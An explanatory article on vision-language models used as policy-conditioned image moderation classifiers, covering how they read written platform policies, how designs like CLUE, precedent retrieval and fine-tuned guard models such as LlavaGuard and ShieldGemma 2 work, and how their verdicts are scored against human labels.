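# Vision-language models as policy-conditioned content classifiers, and how they are tested against human moderation decisions

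## What a policy-conditioned image classifier is

In content moderation, people and software decide which posts, images and videos may stay up on a platform such as a social network, a marketplace or a school website. A policy-conditioned classifier is a program that takes the content and the platform's written rules as input and returns a verdict of violating or allowed. For pictures, the program is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Because the rules are an input, a platform can change them by editing a document instead of building a new classifier.

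A policy flip occurs when one moderation policy allows an image and another prohibits it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a catalogue of policies for different kinds of platform, two of which lead to opposite verdicts on a photograph of a modern handgun in a museum case. The policy for a site for military-history enthusiasts permits real modern weapons and specifically mentions museum displays. The policy for schools and children blocks every firearm, along with kitchen knives, toy guns and lightsabers, and its exception for historical records applies only when none of these things is in the picture. Moderators at both sites would agree that the photograph shows a real gun behind glass, but those applying the policy for schools and children would have to remove it.

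So "violating" does not describe an image in the way that "blurred" does. It describes a relation between content and policy:

y = f(x, P)

Here x is the content, P is the policy, and y is the verdict (1 for violating, 0 for allowed). Many classifiers first estimate a probability. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines the task as estimating the probability that the content violates the policy, then comparing it with a threshold.

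Song and colleagues make f explicit for their catalogue. They first record facts about the image that don't depend on any policy, such as whether it shows a real modern weapon, exposed genitals or a medical setting. They then express each policy as a logical rule over those facts. The school rule blocks any image that shows a real modern weapon, while the military-history rule doesn't use that fact. Other rules contain a policy exception, which permits content that the policy would otherwise prohibit. For instance, the policy for medical and educational sites blocks exposed genitals unless the image is medical or educational, so it allows an anatomical plate. Real policies are seldom this easy to express as logic, because many of their terms, such as intent, context and harm, require judgment.

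A policy-conditioned image classifier has to judge an image by the policy it is given, rather than by common sense. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately severe policy that prohibits a picture of a couple embracing, and a deliberately lax one that allows an image of self-harm. A classifier that has only learned what most people find harmful gets both images wrong.

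Those policies are deliberately extreme, but ordinary revisions also change labels. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu to study hostility between men and women. After a policy change, 10,000 of these posts received a different label, even though their content was the same. The collection was also meant for studying policy changes, so that one-fifth share probably doesn't represent the platform as a whole.

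### What a moderation policy contains

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark ModerationBench, divides platform policies into labels, rationale and details. Labels name and define the categories of content that moderators look for. The rationale gives the principles behind the labels. The details explain how to apply each label, including its scope and exceptions.

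Bluesky's label "rude" shows why the division matters. The label covers impolite content, including crude language, that has no constructive purpose. The rationale includes a general principle of respecting others. The details exempt harsh criticism that has some substance, as well as crude language aimed at a situation or an object in exasperation or excitement. A moderator who had only the label would flag much ordinary swearing. A violating verdict also doesn't have to mean removal. Bluesky allows consensual adult content that carries the right label, so a classifier there has to identify material that may well stay up.

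Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Most of the gap between Bluesky and Meta is in the details, which take up 1,198 words at Bluesky and 21,288 at Meta. Bluesky's internal rulebook may be longer than its count suggests. The company does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues reconstructed the details, mainly from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

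In *CoPE*, a paper on a text-only classifier that reads policies, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out that platforms mostly do not let frontline reviewers use discretion. Hundreds or thousands of people need something close to a black-and-white code to apply the same rules consistently, so the policy team keeps adding clauses as new edge cases turn up. Longer policies therefore tend to be more exact, but they are also harder for anyone to hold in mind at once.

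Many decisions under these policies depend on exceptions. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) sets out a default image policy that lists, for every category, what content "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. Under weapons, the first list includes illegal weapons shown with intent to promote violence, and the second includes weapons in a legal and safe context with no sign of intent to harm. The second list allows the museum handgun, but a classifier has to recognise the museum and connect it to that line of the policy to reach the right decision.

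### Classifiers with the rules built in

Earlier image classifiers took only the picture as input, not P. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes them as typically consisting of a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a "head", a small component that sorts those numbers into classes. NudeNet, a nudity detector, is a neural network trained from scratch on labelled photographs. Many others build on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared numerical space, so that a program can measure how well a picture matches a phrase.

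Q16 is a widely used CLIP-based detector. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it to help people document what large image datasets contain. They used a set of images representing social and moral norms to learn two artificial "phrases", one for acceptable content and one for inappropriate content. Q16 compares each new image with both. They made it conservative so that it would catch everything that might be inappropriate and leave the checking to a later step.

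That choice works for an audit but causes trouble in moderation. Helff and colleagues examined the images that Q16 had flagged in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition training set, and found that it had failed to separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones. Other detectors are too narrow. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeVision* that many cover a single domain, such as nudity or violence. Helff and colleagues tested two pornography filters on a set covering nine kinds of harm, and both did no better than chance because they passed nearly everything that wasn't pornography.

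In all of these systems, the policy exists only in the training labels. If a platform decides to permit images of guns in museums, its engineers have to collect examples of the new distinction, have people label them, retrain the model and deploy it. Piao and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Chakrabarti and colleagues all criticize this process. Each group proposes a replacement, but the criticism follows from the design of these systems. Moving a classifier's threshold makes it stricter or laxer overall and can't create a single exception.

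Some platforms reduce the problem by putting editable rules on top of a fixed classifier. Hive's classifier returns scores for 128 classes, and Bluesky's code turns those scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. Bluesky can rewrite that code without retraining the classifier, but it cannot write a rule about a distinction that Hive does not score.

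### Models that read the policy

A VLM can take the policy as part of its instructions. In zero-shot use, it follows instructions without examples or training for the task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A guard model is one fine-tuned to judge whether content is safe. LlavaGuard was an early guard model that takes the policy as an input.

Using a VLM is not enough to make a classifier policy-conditioned. Qu and colleagues point out that a model told only to classify an image as safe or unsafe falls back on its internal criteria. Those criteria are a fixed, unwritten policy. Many guard models also come with a set list of harms. Piao and colleagues count 14 categories for Meta's Llama Guard and six for Google's ShieldGemma. Even when a model receives the policy, its verdict may not depend on it. The notation f(x, P) specifies only the inputs,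 so the effect of P on the verdict has to be tested.

P can also be a library of decided cases, as in Lu and colleagues' system. The system finds the stored posts most similar to a new one, and each sufficiently close match counts as a vote for its own label. When the policy changes, the platform relabels the cases. They chose cases over a written policy because small differences in the wording or layout of a prompt can change a language model's verdict on identical content.

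### Moderating posts and screening AI systems

Companies often build guard models to screen what users ask of a chatbot or image generator and what it returns. Social networks have the related job of finding the few harmful items among what people post to one another. Both jobs cover some of the same content, such as sexual images, but chatbot companies also worry about requests for dangerous instructions, while much of the harmful content on social networks is insults and harassment between people.

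Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that models built to protect chatbots, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, may not suit content posted by a platform's users. Helff and colleagues make the same point about Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations between people and AI. Researchers still often test such models on platform moderation. Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 and another guard model, Shieldstral, on Bluesky posts, and Song and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 on images under changing policies. A poor score in tests like these is good evidence against using the model to moderate a platform, but weak evidence about how well it protects a chatbot.

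### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To score a classifier, we compare its verdict on each item with a reference label, usually a human decision. Two possible verdicts and two possible labels give four outcomes. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 posts, of which 25 violate the policy. The prevalence, or share of posts that violate the policy, is therefore 2.5%, close to the 2.7% that Majumdar and colleagues' annotators found in a random sample of Bluesky posts.

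| | Reference label: violating | Reference label: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: violating** | 18 true positives | 12 false positives | 30 |
| **Verdict: allowed** | 7 false negatives | 963 true negatives | 970 |
| **Total** | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

A false positive, also called over-flagging, is an allowed post that the classifier marks as violating. A false negative is a violation that it misses. Whether a decision is an error depends on the policy. If a classifier passes the museum handgun, that is a true negative on the military-history site and a false negative on the school site. The flagging rate is the share of all items that the classifier marks as violating, here 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

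Precision is the share of flagged items that really violate the policy:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 18 / 30 = 60%

Recall is the share of violations that the classifier finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 18 / 25 = 72%

Either number is easy to push up alone. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. One that flags almost nothing can have perfect precision, and this happens in practice: on the LlavaGuard test images, Helff and colleagues measured 100% precision for Llama Guard 3 Vision and a recall of 0.56%. For that reason many studies report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

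F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 for the table is about 65%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 in that test is therefore about 1%, while an ordinary average would be 50%.

Raising the threshold on the estimated probability usually improves precision and lowers recall. F1 gives the two equal weight, which few platforms would choose. A children's site can accept removing some harmless pictures if it misses very few violations, but a military-history archive that removed 12 legitimate exhibits for every 18 real violations would soon get complaints from its users.

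## Giving a general model a written policy and reading its verdict

A platform can use a general-purpose VLM as a zero-shot moderator by sending it a prompt that contains the policy and the post. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that individual labelling mistakes tend to average out in a large training set, but flaws in a prompt don't, because the model has to get the policy's whole meaning from that one document. The usual way to check whether a model interprets the policy as intended is to compare its verdicts with human ones.

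Suppose a local-history forum has three rules: members may not post images of real firearms, except in museum displays; they may not post images of bloody injuries; and they may not offer weapons for sale. One member posts a photograph of a handgun in a museum case, with the caption "Seen at the regimental museum today". The correct verdict is "allowed".

### The whole policy in one prompt

The simplest design puts the policy, the content and the instructions into a single request. Majumdar and colleagues used a typical layout for Bluesky posts. Their prompt describes the model as an expert content moderator, then gives the community guidelines, the labelling rules with their exceptions, the post's text and images, and the format of the reply. It also includes a reminder that permitted content may still need a label. The model must choose exactly one category, from S1 (porn) to S10 (other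 unsafe content), or S0 for no moderation, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It returns both answers as JSON, a text format that programs can read.

On the history forum, the model would receive all three rules along with the photograph and caption. The exception appears next to the firearms rule, so the model has the information it needs to return "allowed".

Many designs ask for more than a verdict. *OmniGuard* (2025), a paper on guard models for text, images, video and audio, writes the reply as

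f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

where G is the set of guidelines, y is the safety label, c is the category and e is a written critique. The model in *SingGuard* (2026) names the specific rule that the content triggered. That makes errors easier to diagnose. If the forum's model flags the handgun as a weapon for sale, rewording the firearms rule won't help.

The model's written rationale deserves less trust than its verdict. Majumdar and colleagues asked for the verdict first, then asked for an explanation and verbatim policy quotations in a second message. This kept the second request from influencing the verdict, but it meant the model was justifying an answer it had already given.

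Long prompts may reduce accuracy. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, tested models on the UnsafeBench images, which cover 11 policies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an F1 of 0.712 when the prompt contained one policy at a time and 0.584 when it contained all 11. Prompt length can explain at most part of that drop, because a single-policy prompt also identifies the kind of harm to look for. Newer models seem to handle long prompts better, since most of those that Majumdar and colleagues tested did better with more policy detail.

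### One yes/no question per rule

A platform can instead turn each rule into a question and flag the post if any answer is yes. The forum would ask whether the post shows a real firearm outside a museum display, whether it shows a bloody injury, and whether it offers a weapon for sale. Each question is short, and a yes shows which rule the post was flagged under. But each question must include its rule's exceptions. If a programmer shortens the first one to "Does the post show a real firearm?", even a perfectly accurate model will answer yes to a photograph of a museum display, and the forum will remove a post that its rules allow.

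False positives also add up. If n questions make independent errors, each with a false-positive rate of q, the share of allowed posts that at least one question flags is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 20 questions and a false positive rate of 1% each, the overall false positive rate is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. In a stream of 1,000 posts with 25 violations, that would produce about 178 false positives. Precision would be about 12% even if the classifier caught every violation. To hold the overall rate at 1%, each question would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

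The 18% figure assumes that errors on the 20 questions are independent. If they all occur on the same posts, the overall rate stays at 1%, and if no two occur on the same post, it reaches 20%. The rate for a real policy is probably in between, since a beach photograph can cause errors on both a question about nudity and one about sexual content.

Majumdar and colleagues' test of Shieldstral, a small guard model from the French company Mistral, may show this build-up in practice. Shieldstral answers one yes/no question per call, and they asked it ten about each post, one per harm label, supplying the full policy every time. It flagged 34% of the random Bluesky sample, though only 2.7% of the posts were violations. A false-positive rate of about 4% per question would produce that result if the errors were independent. A larger general-purpose Mistral model, given the policy in a single prompt,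 flagged just under 10%. The two models differ in size and training, so flagging a post on any single yes may not explain the whole difference. Shieldstral found 96% of the violations, which could make the design useful as a first filter before human review.

Mistral's developer guide, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, also shows how to list several harms and ask once whether the content is unsafe under any of them. This is cheaper than asking separate questions, but it returns a single score instead of one for each harm. In the guide's example, a message calls someone an idiot and says they will get "what's coming". Separate questions give it scores of 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech.

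### Turning "yes" and "no" into a score

Those scores come from the model's probabilities. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. A program can read off how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". *Shieldstral* (2026), the paper on Mistral's model, gives the formula

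s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the logits of the two tokens. Suppose that, for the forum's firearms question, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "no" a probability of 0.78, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Then s = 0.12 / 0.90, or about 0.13. That is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the photograph stays up.

The platform can change the threshold without running the model again. In one of Mistral's examples, a moderator for a children's education site checks a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The request scores 0.531, so a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 flags it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it pass.

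A score of 0.531 can be read as a 53% chance that the request breaks the rule only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items scoring around 0.8 are violations, and so on along the scale. Checking this requires reference labels. By itself, the score measures the model's preference between two words after one particular prompt. Doubt about what the picture shows, doubt about what the rule covers and a general tendency to answer "no" all affect the score, so a moderator can't tell which of them produced a score near 0.5. Scores near 0 or 1 can also be wrong. The 1-to-5 confidence rating in Majumdar and colleagues' prompt needs the same calibration check.

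The formula also leaves out the probabilities of all other tokens. If the model is about to write a refusal, "yes" might have a probability of 0.02 and "no" a probability of 0.01. The score is then 0.67, and the program flags the post even though the model was not going to give a verdict.

Even an uncalibrated score can be useful for ranking posts or deciding which ones need further analysis. In its hybrid mode, *SingGuard* first gives only a safe or unsafe label and stops if its confidence is high. A slower mode works through the policy rule by rule.

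### CLUE: checkable conditions and corrected scores

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combine these ideas in CLUE, a method that uses an existing VLM without further training.

In the first two steps, before any image arrives, a language model rates how objective each rule is on a scale of 1 to 10 and rewrites any rule that scores below 9. One rule prohibited images of people in swimwear or underwear with their legs spread "in a suggestive way". The rewritten rule prohibits legs spread at an angle of more than 90 degrees. Accuracy was 74% with the old rule and 98% with the new one, on 100 generated images for each. The new rule is easier to apply, but it changes what is prohibited, since it bans a picture of a swimmer doing the splits before a race and permits a suggestive pose at 80 degrees.

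A language model then breaks each rule into conditions that the VLM can check one at a time. The forum's firearms rule would become:

[a real firearm is visible] AND [the firearm is outside a museum display]

Some policy rules apply only if a post meets several conditions. Requiring every condition reduces false positives but causes the model to miss more violations. If a rule has three conditions and the model recognises each one 95% of the time, it recognises all three only about 86% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

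CLUE first uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to each rule, and skips the rules with low similarity. In Wang and colleagues' test, this removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those that the images violated. CLUE would probably skip the forum's rule about bloody injuries at this step. The VLM then answers a yes/no question about each condition of the remaining rules, and CLUE computes s from the probabilities.

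A threshold of 0.5 works badly at this point, because models lean towards one answer before they see anything. Wang and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, an open-weight VLM, whether visible injuries indicated imminent death. It scored below 0.5 on a large share of the images that did show such injuries. CLUE therefore asks each question a second time without the image. If s₀ is the score without the image, their settings work out as follows:

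- if s < 0.7 × s₀, the condition is false
- if s > 0.8 + 0.2 × s₀, the condition is true
- anything in between needs another check

With s₀ at 0.10, CLUE rejects the condition if the score is below 0.07 and accepts it if the score is above 0.82. It leaves a score of 0.30 undecided, whereas an ordinary threshold would treat it as a "no".

The next check deals with misleading surroundings. One VLM, for instance, inferred from blood on the ground and on an animal's legs that its throat had been slit. CLUE uses an object detector to find the central object, removes that region and asks the question again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, CLUE counts the condition as true. If the condition is still undecided, the VLM reasons about it in words and then summarises its conclusion as JSON.

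For the handgun, the condition that a real firearm is visible should pass easily. The condition that it is outside a museum display should fail at the first comparison, because the glass case makes a "yes" less likely than it was with no image. CLUE would then allow the post. Removing the central object helps more with conditions about objects than with conditions about settings, because the setting remains in the image.

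Wang and colleagues tested CLUE on about 1,400 generated images, half of which violated one of 14 rules and half of which nearly did. With InternVL2-76B, CLUE reached an accuracy of 94.8% and an F1 of 0.949, compared with 85.5% and 0.846 when the same model was given all the rules in one prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose much more, from 65.9% to 87.4%. Without the corrected scores, CLUE's accuracy with the smaller model fell to 66.6%, almost the same as with the single prompt. For that model at least, correcting the scores for bias seems to have mattered more than splitting up the policy.

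These results are weaker evidence about real policies because an image generator made the pictures to fit the rules, and none of the 14 rules has an exception for medicine, art or education. CLUE is also slow, taking 22 seconds per image with the small model on one Nvidia A100 processor and 102 seconds with the large model on four. Wang and colleagues suggest using it to label training data for a faster classifier.

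### Past decisions as examples

A platform can also show the model earlier decisions and let it judge by analogy. In one of Majumdar and colleagues' designs, the prompt contains ten moderated posts per label and ten safe ones. The example images took up so much of the prompt that the researchers had to cut the policy down to its label descriptions. For open-weight models, they also split the task into three calls, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content, and flagged the post if any call did, so the final verdict is again an OR, but of only three terms.

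Yang and colleagues select examples to suit each image. Their system stores precedents, each with an image, a caption, a label, a rationale and the relevant policy. To build the collection, a VLM captions a labelled image, judges it and explains its judgment. If the judgment matches the human label, the system stores the result. Otherwise, it tells the model its analysis was wrong, asks it to criticise and revise the caption, and lets it try again. The second attempt raised the share of labelled images that yielded a precedent from 75% to 90%. But telling the model it was wrong on a yes/no question reveals the right answer, so some of the extra rationales may be after-the-fact justifications.

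For a new image, the system finds the most similar stored image and adds that image's policy and rationale to the prompt. With 16 labelled images per policy, this raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.726, from 0.584 when the prompt listed all 11 policies. LLaVA, a smaller open-weight model, went from 0.552 to 0.613. When Yang and colleagues gave LLaVA the policies plus randomly chosen examples, its F1 fell to 0.336, much lower than with no examples.

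The verdict on the handgun would therefore depend on its nearest neighbour. If that is a rifle in another museum, the stored rationale will cite the display case, but if it is a pistol on a gun shop's counter, the prompt will contain an argument for flagging. Retrieval also determines which rule the model considers, so the model may never check a post against the rule it breaks.

### Refusals, blocked posts and unreadable replies

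Moderation tests send models the material that providers try to keep out of them. A provider's filter may block a post before the model processes it, so the program gets back an error or nothing. Or the model may process the post and decline to answer. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, explain that a platform can't fix this just by rewriting its policy, because the provider's instructions outrank those of its customers. The forum can write that museum firearms are fine, but that instruction ranks below the provider's.

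In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, refusals were rare. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 0.1% to 0.2% of posts in some set-ups and up to 0.7% of those that Bluesky had already labelled. The open-weight models, run on the researchers' own machines, refused none. Rates this low hardly change a score, but refusals are likely to cluster on violating posts, and dropping refused posts makes a test easier.

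The invented 1,000-post example from the previous section shows how much the counting rule can matter. Suppose four of the seven violations the classifier missed were really refusals, and the model refused no allowed posts.

| Treatment of the four refusals | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 86% | 71% |
| Count them as "allowed" | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| Count them as "violating" | 65% | 88% | 75% |

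A model may refuse to classify an anatomical illustration as readily as pornography, so a refusal isn't a verdict. A test should keep refused and blocked posts in the total and report refusal and block rates separately for violating and allowed posts. It should then score these posts according to what the platform would do with them. If the platform leaves up posts that have no verdict, a refused violation is a miss. If it sends them to a human, they are referrals and should count toward the reviewers' workload.

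A reply can also fail because the model returns broken JSON, invents a category or keeps reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Majumdar and colleagues limited reasoning to 3,000 tokens and penalised repetition to prevent endless replies. Palla and colleagues used constrained decoding, which restricts the model to the permitted categories. This makes the answer readable, but it can also force a verdict from a model that would otherwise have refused. A fair procedure gives every model the same fixed number of retries, then records any remaining failure and scores it like a refusal.

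Mistral's sample code looks for "yes" and "no" among the 20 most probable tokens. If neither is there, the version for production servers gives both the same placeholder value, and the score is exactly 0.5. The code flags only scores above 0.5, so the post passes with no sign of a failure. The version for local use would crash with a division by zero, which is less convenient but much safer because the failure is visible.

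### Sensitivity to wording

Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's phrasing affects GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 2,115 text descriptions from requests for music playlists. They rewrote the policy in several ways while trying to keep its meaning. A version with bullet points and sections had the highest accuracy, and a wordy one had the lowest. Adding facts and examples to the policy improved average accuracy, so the wordy version probably did worse because of padding rather than length. The test covered one small model and no images, so the effect on a VLM could be larger or smaller.

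Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were 78.9% and 79.0% accurate but gave different predictions for some of the same requests. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A change in punctuation can therefore determine whether a particular user's post is removed, even when the platform's overall accuracy barely changes.

A test should therefore run several reasonable versions of the prompt and report the range of scores, as Palla and colleagues recommend, along with the share of items whose verdict changes. Neumann and colleagues also call for sensitivity analyses, including tests of how a policy interacts with the other prompts in the stack. Researchers should choose their final wording using items they don't use for scoring. Yang and colleagues tried several prompt templates and reported the best result for each model they did not fine-tune.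 If they compared the templates on the test images, those F1 scores are probably a little too high.

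## Fine-tuning models to follow a policy

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, engineers give the model an image, a policy and a reference answer, then adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. If every training example has the same policy, the model can get a perfect score on them without using the policy, and the platform ends up with f(x) instead of f(x, P). Much of the work since 2024 has gone into training methods that make the model's answers depend on the policy.

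### LlavaGuard: exceptions made by flipping labels

Helff and colleagues presented LlavaGuard at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, about a year after its first release. They started with the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of pictures for research on moral judgment. It had many violent images but almost no sexual content, so they added images from Google and Bing until each of nine categories had at least 100: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. People labelled each image under LlavaGuard's default policy.

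To teach the model that policies can change, Helff and colleagues took images that violated the default policy and changed the policy to allow the violated category. For example, a picture of an illegal weapon would appear with a policy that placed no restrictions on weapons, and its label would change from unsafe to safe. From these examples alone, the model would learn to label an image safe whenever the policy exempted any category. The researchers therefore added examples that exempted up to three categories the image did not violate and kept the label unsafe. To label both kinds correctly, the model has to check whether the policy exempts the category that the image falls under.

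The model also learned to write a rationale. Helff and colleagues generated the training rationales by giving a VLM the correct rating and category, because rationales generated without this information often didn't reflect the policy.

The final dataset has 5,466 samples, of which 4,571 are for training, 71 for validation and 824 for testing. On the test set, the 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard had a balanced accuracy of 90.8%, which is the average of its accuracy on violating images and on allowed ones. GPT-4o scored 72.9%, and the untuned model that LlavaGuard was built on scored 60.8%. Fine-tuning improved recall the most, from 29% to 91%, while precision rose from 75% to 88%. The comparison with GPT-4o used a November 2024 version, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

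This method changes the default policy only by permitting entire categories, so the model never trains on a policy that bans something the default allows or that changes a single exception. The flipped labels don't teach finer distinctions, such as permitting guns in museums but prohibiting them in gun shops. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators mostly worked from the default policy and recommend collecting labels under varying policies.

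### Larger training sets: ShieldGemma 2 and SafeVision

A few thousand images is a small training set, and human labels are expensive. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on Google's guard model of the same name, describes using other models to generate both images and labels. The guard model has 4 billion parameters and takes a policy as input, but its training covers only three policies: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore.

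For each policy, Google's software produced branching lists of topics, settings, places and art styles, then combined entries into prompts. One prompt describes a Pointillist painting of a man firing an AK-47 into a market in Marrakech. An image generator turned the prompts into about 10,000 images per policy. The team added 120,000 real web images, chosen because a text classifier had rated their captions as possibly harmful. Gemini 2 Flash, a larger Google model, supplied the training labels.

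The team also looked for borderline cases by finding prompts on which an earlier ShieldGemma disagreed with a larger Gemini-based judge. Leaving out the images made from these prompts lowered F1 from 93.7% to 91.3% for dangerous content and from 85.0% to 82.3% for violence.

The main test used about 500 generated images per policy. ShieldGemma 2's F1 was 88.6% for sexual content, 93.7% for dangerous content and 85.0% for violence, compared with 82.5%, 84.2% and 80.1% for the untuned Gemma 3. GPT-4o mini found every violent image, but its precision was 40%. Google's pipeline produced the test images and many of the training images, so these scores probably overstate how well ShieldGemma 2 would do on images from other sources.

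Xu and colleagues built SafeVision's training set from real images in LAION-400M, a large collection scraped from the web. A classifier picked out images that might be harmful, and an image stayed in the set only if four VLMs all assigned it the same category. The researchers gave each image six different question-and-answer pairs because training on one repeated kind of question quickly damaged a model's understanding of images and its adherence to policies.

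Training ran in rounds. After each round, GPT-4o examined the validation images that SafeVision had misclassified. If they showed content that the policy didn't cover, GPT-4o updated the policy, and a group of VLMs filtered the data again under the new version. Updating the policy automatically is convenient for building a dataset, but on a real platform a gap may be deliberate, and the policy team should decide whether to close it.

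SafeVision was 92.0% accurate on images from this collection and 91.3% accurate on a separate set of 2,863 images that people had labelled in 15 categories. Xu and colleagues report that it led GPT-4o by 8.6% and 15.5% respectively. The result on the separate set is the better evidence, because requiring four VLMs to agree removes many of the hardest images from the main collection. However, about three quarters of the separate set is AI-generated.

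### UnsafeBench and its labels

All of these tests use the developers' own images and categories. UnsafeBench provides an outside check, and many later papers report a score on it. Qu and colleagues collected about 10,000 images for it, taking real ones from LAION-5B, another web collection, and AI-generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made with tools such as Stable Diffusion. Human annotators labelled the images for 11 kinds of unsafe content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. About 8,100 images are for training and 2,000 for testing. The AI-generated images tend to be noisier and more complex than the real ones, so a classifier trained on one kind may do worse on the other.

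UnsafeBench has no detailed policy to put in a prompt, so Piao and colleagues supplied OpenAI's content policy instead. A model can apply that policy correctly and still be marked wrong, because the annotators separated safe from unsafe images differently.

The relabelling in *ShieldGemma 2* shows how much labels depend on the policy. Google's team took the 603 test images closest to its three policies and relabelled them under its own rules. Many images that had counted as unsafe became safe. Too few violations remained for violence and dangerous content to calculate F1, so the team's main measure for those policies was the share of allowed images that each model passed. For sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 64.2%, well below its 88.6% on Google's generated images.

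The same test gave early evidence that a guard model can keep applying the policy it was trained on even when the prompt contains a different one. Under its original violence policy, LlavaGuard passed only 13% of the images that Google's labels marked as allowed. Putting Google's policy in the prompt raised this to 40%, but the untuned Gemma 3 passed 57% with the same policy, and ShieldGemma 2, which was trained on that policy, passed 96%.

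### Overfitting, and reinforcement learning as a remedy

A model overfits when it learns features of its training examples that don't carry over to other cases. Piao and colleagues examined this with QwenGuard-7B, a relative of LlavaGuard built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They compared it with an untuned Qwen model and a version they trained on the same data using reinforcement learning.

| Test | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | QwenGuard-7B | Same data, reinforcement learning |
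|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's test images | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| BLINK, a general vision test | 54.7 | 12.1 | 53.6 |
| Average of four general tests, including BLINK | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

QwenGuard gained more than 27 points on the benchmark it was built for, but only about two on UnsafeBench. Its BLINK score fell sharply, probably in part because it had stopped following instructions about format. When Piao and colleagues asked it how many cars were approaching in a street scene and told it to reply with a single letter, it wrote a safety assessment of the street. Although moderators don't need a model to count cars, this failure is a bad sign because applying a new policy also requires following instructions.

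Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing the reference answer, including its wording. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the ones with the correct verdict. In GRPO, the algorithm that Piao and colleagues used, the model writes several answers to the same question. The training program then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

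Suppose the model writes four answers about the museum handgun under the military-history policy, and three of them correctly say "allowed". With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one has about −1.73. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the example has no effect. Training therefore doesn't push a model that already handles a case well towards somebody else's phrasing.

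Reinforcement learning may also overfit less because it changes the model less. Piao and colleagues trained models under one policy at a time. Supervised training on a policy that allows everything produced a model that allowed everything under every other policy, while reinforcement learning left the scores close to those of the untuned model. Training on their most severe policy raised F1 on that policy from 70.3% to 84.4% with supervised training, but only to 72.9% with reinforcement learning. Both trained models did somewhat worse under the most permissive policy, by similar amounts. The gain on UnsafeBench shows that reinforcement learning can teach something that transfers, but varied policies are still needed.

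### SafeGuard-VL: learning to describe harm first

Piao and colleagues' full system, SafeGuard-VL, adds a stage before reinforcement learning. They had noticed that ordinary VLMs describe harmful images vaguely or leave out the harmful part. A model that can't describe what an image shows will have trouble comparing it with a rule.

The researchers collected about 100,000 web images with sexual, violent or illegal content. Qwen2.5-VL wrote a caption for each, and a more permissive model, Gemma 27B, added the missing details while changing as few words as possible. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the edited captions. This stage uses no safe or unsafe labels. The second stage does, using GRPO to reward correct verdicts on LlavaGuard's training images and policies.

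On UnsafeBench, the untuned model's F1 was 41.7%. Training on captions without the restored details raised it to 53.2%, while training on the edited captions instead raised it to 67.0%. Adding reinforcement learning brought it to 72.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the model was trained to apply any policy. At least on this benchmark, the untuned model seems to have struggled largely with recognising or describing harm.

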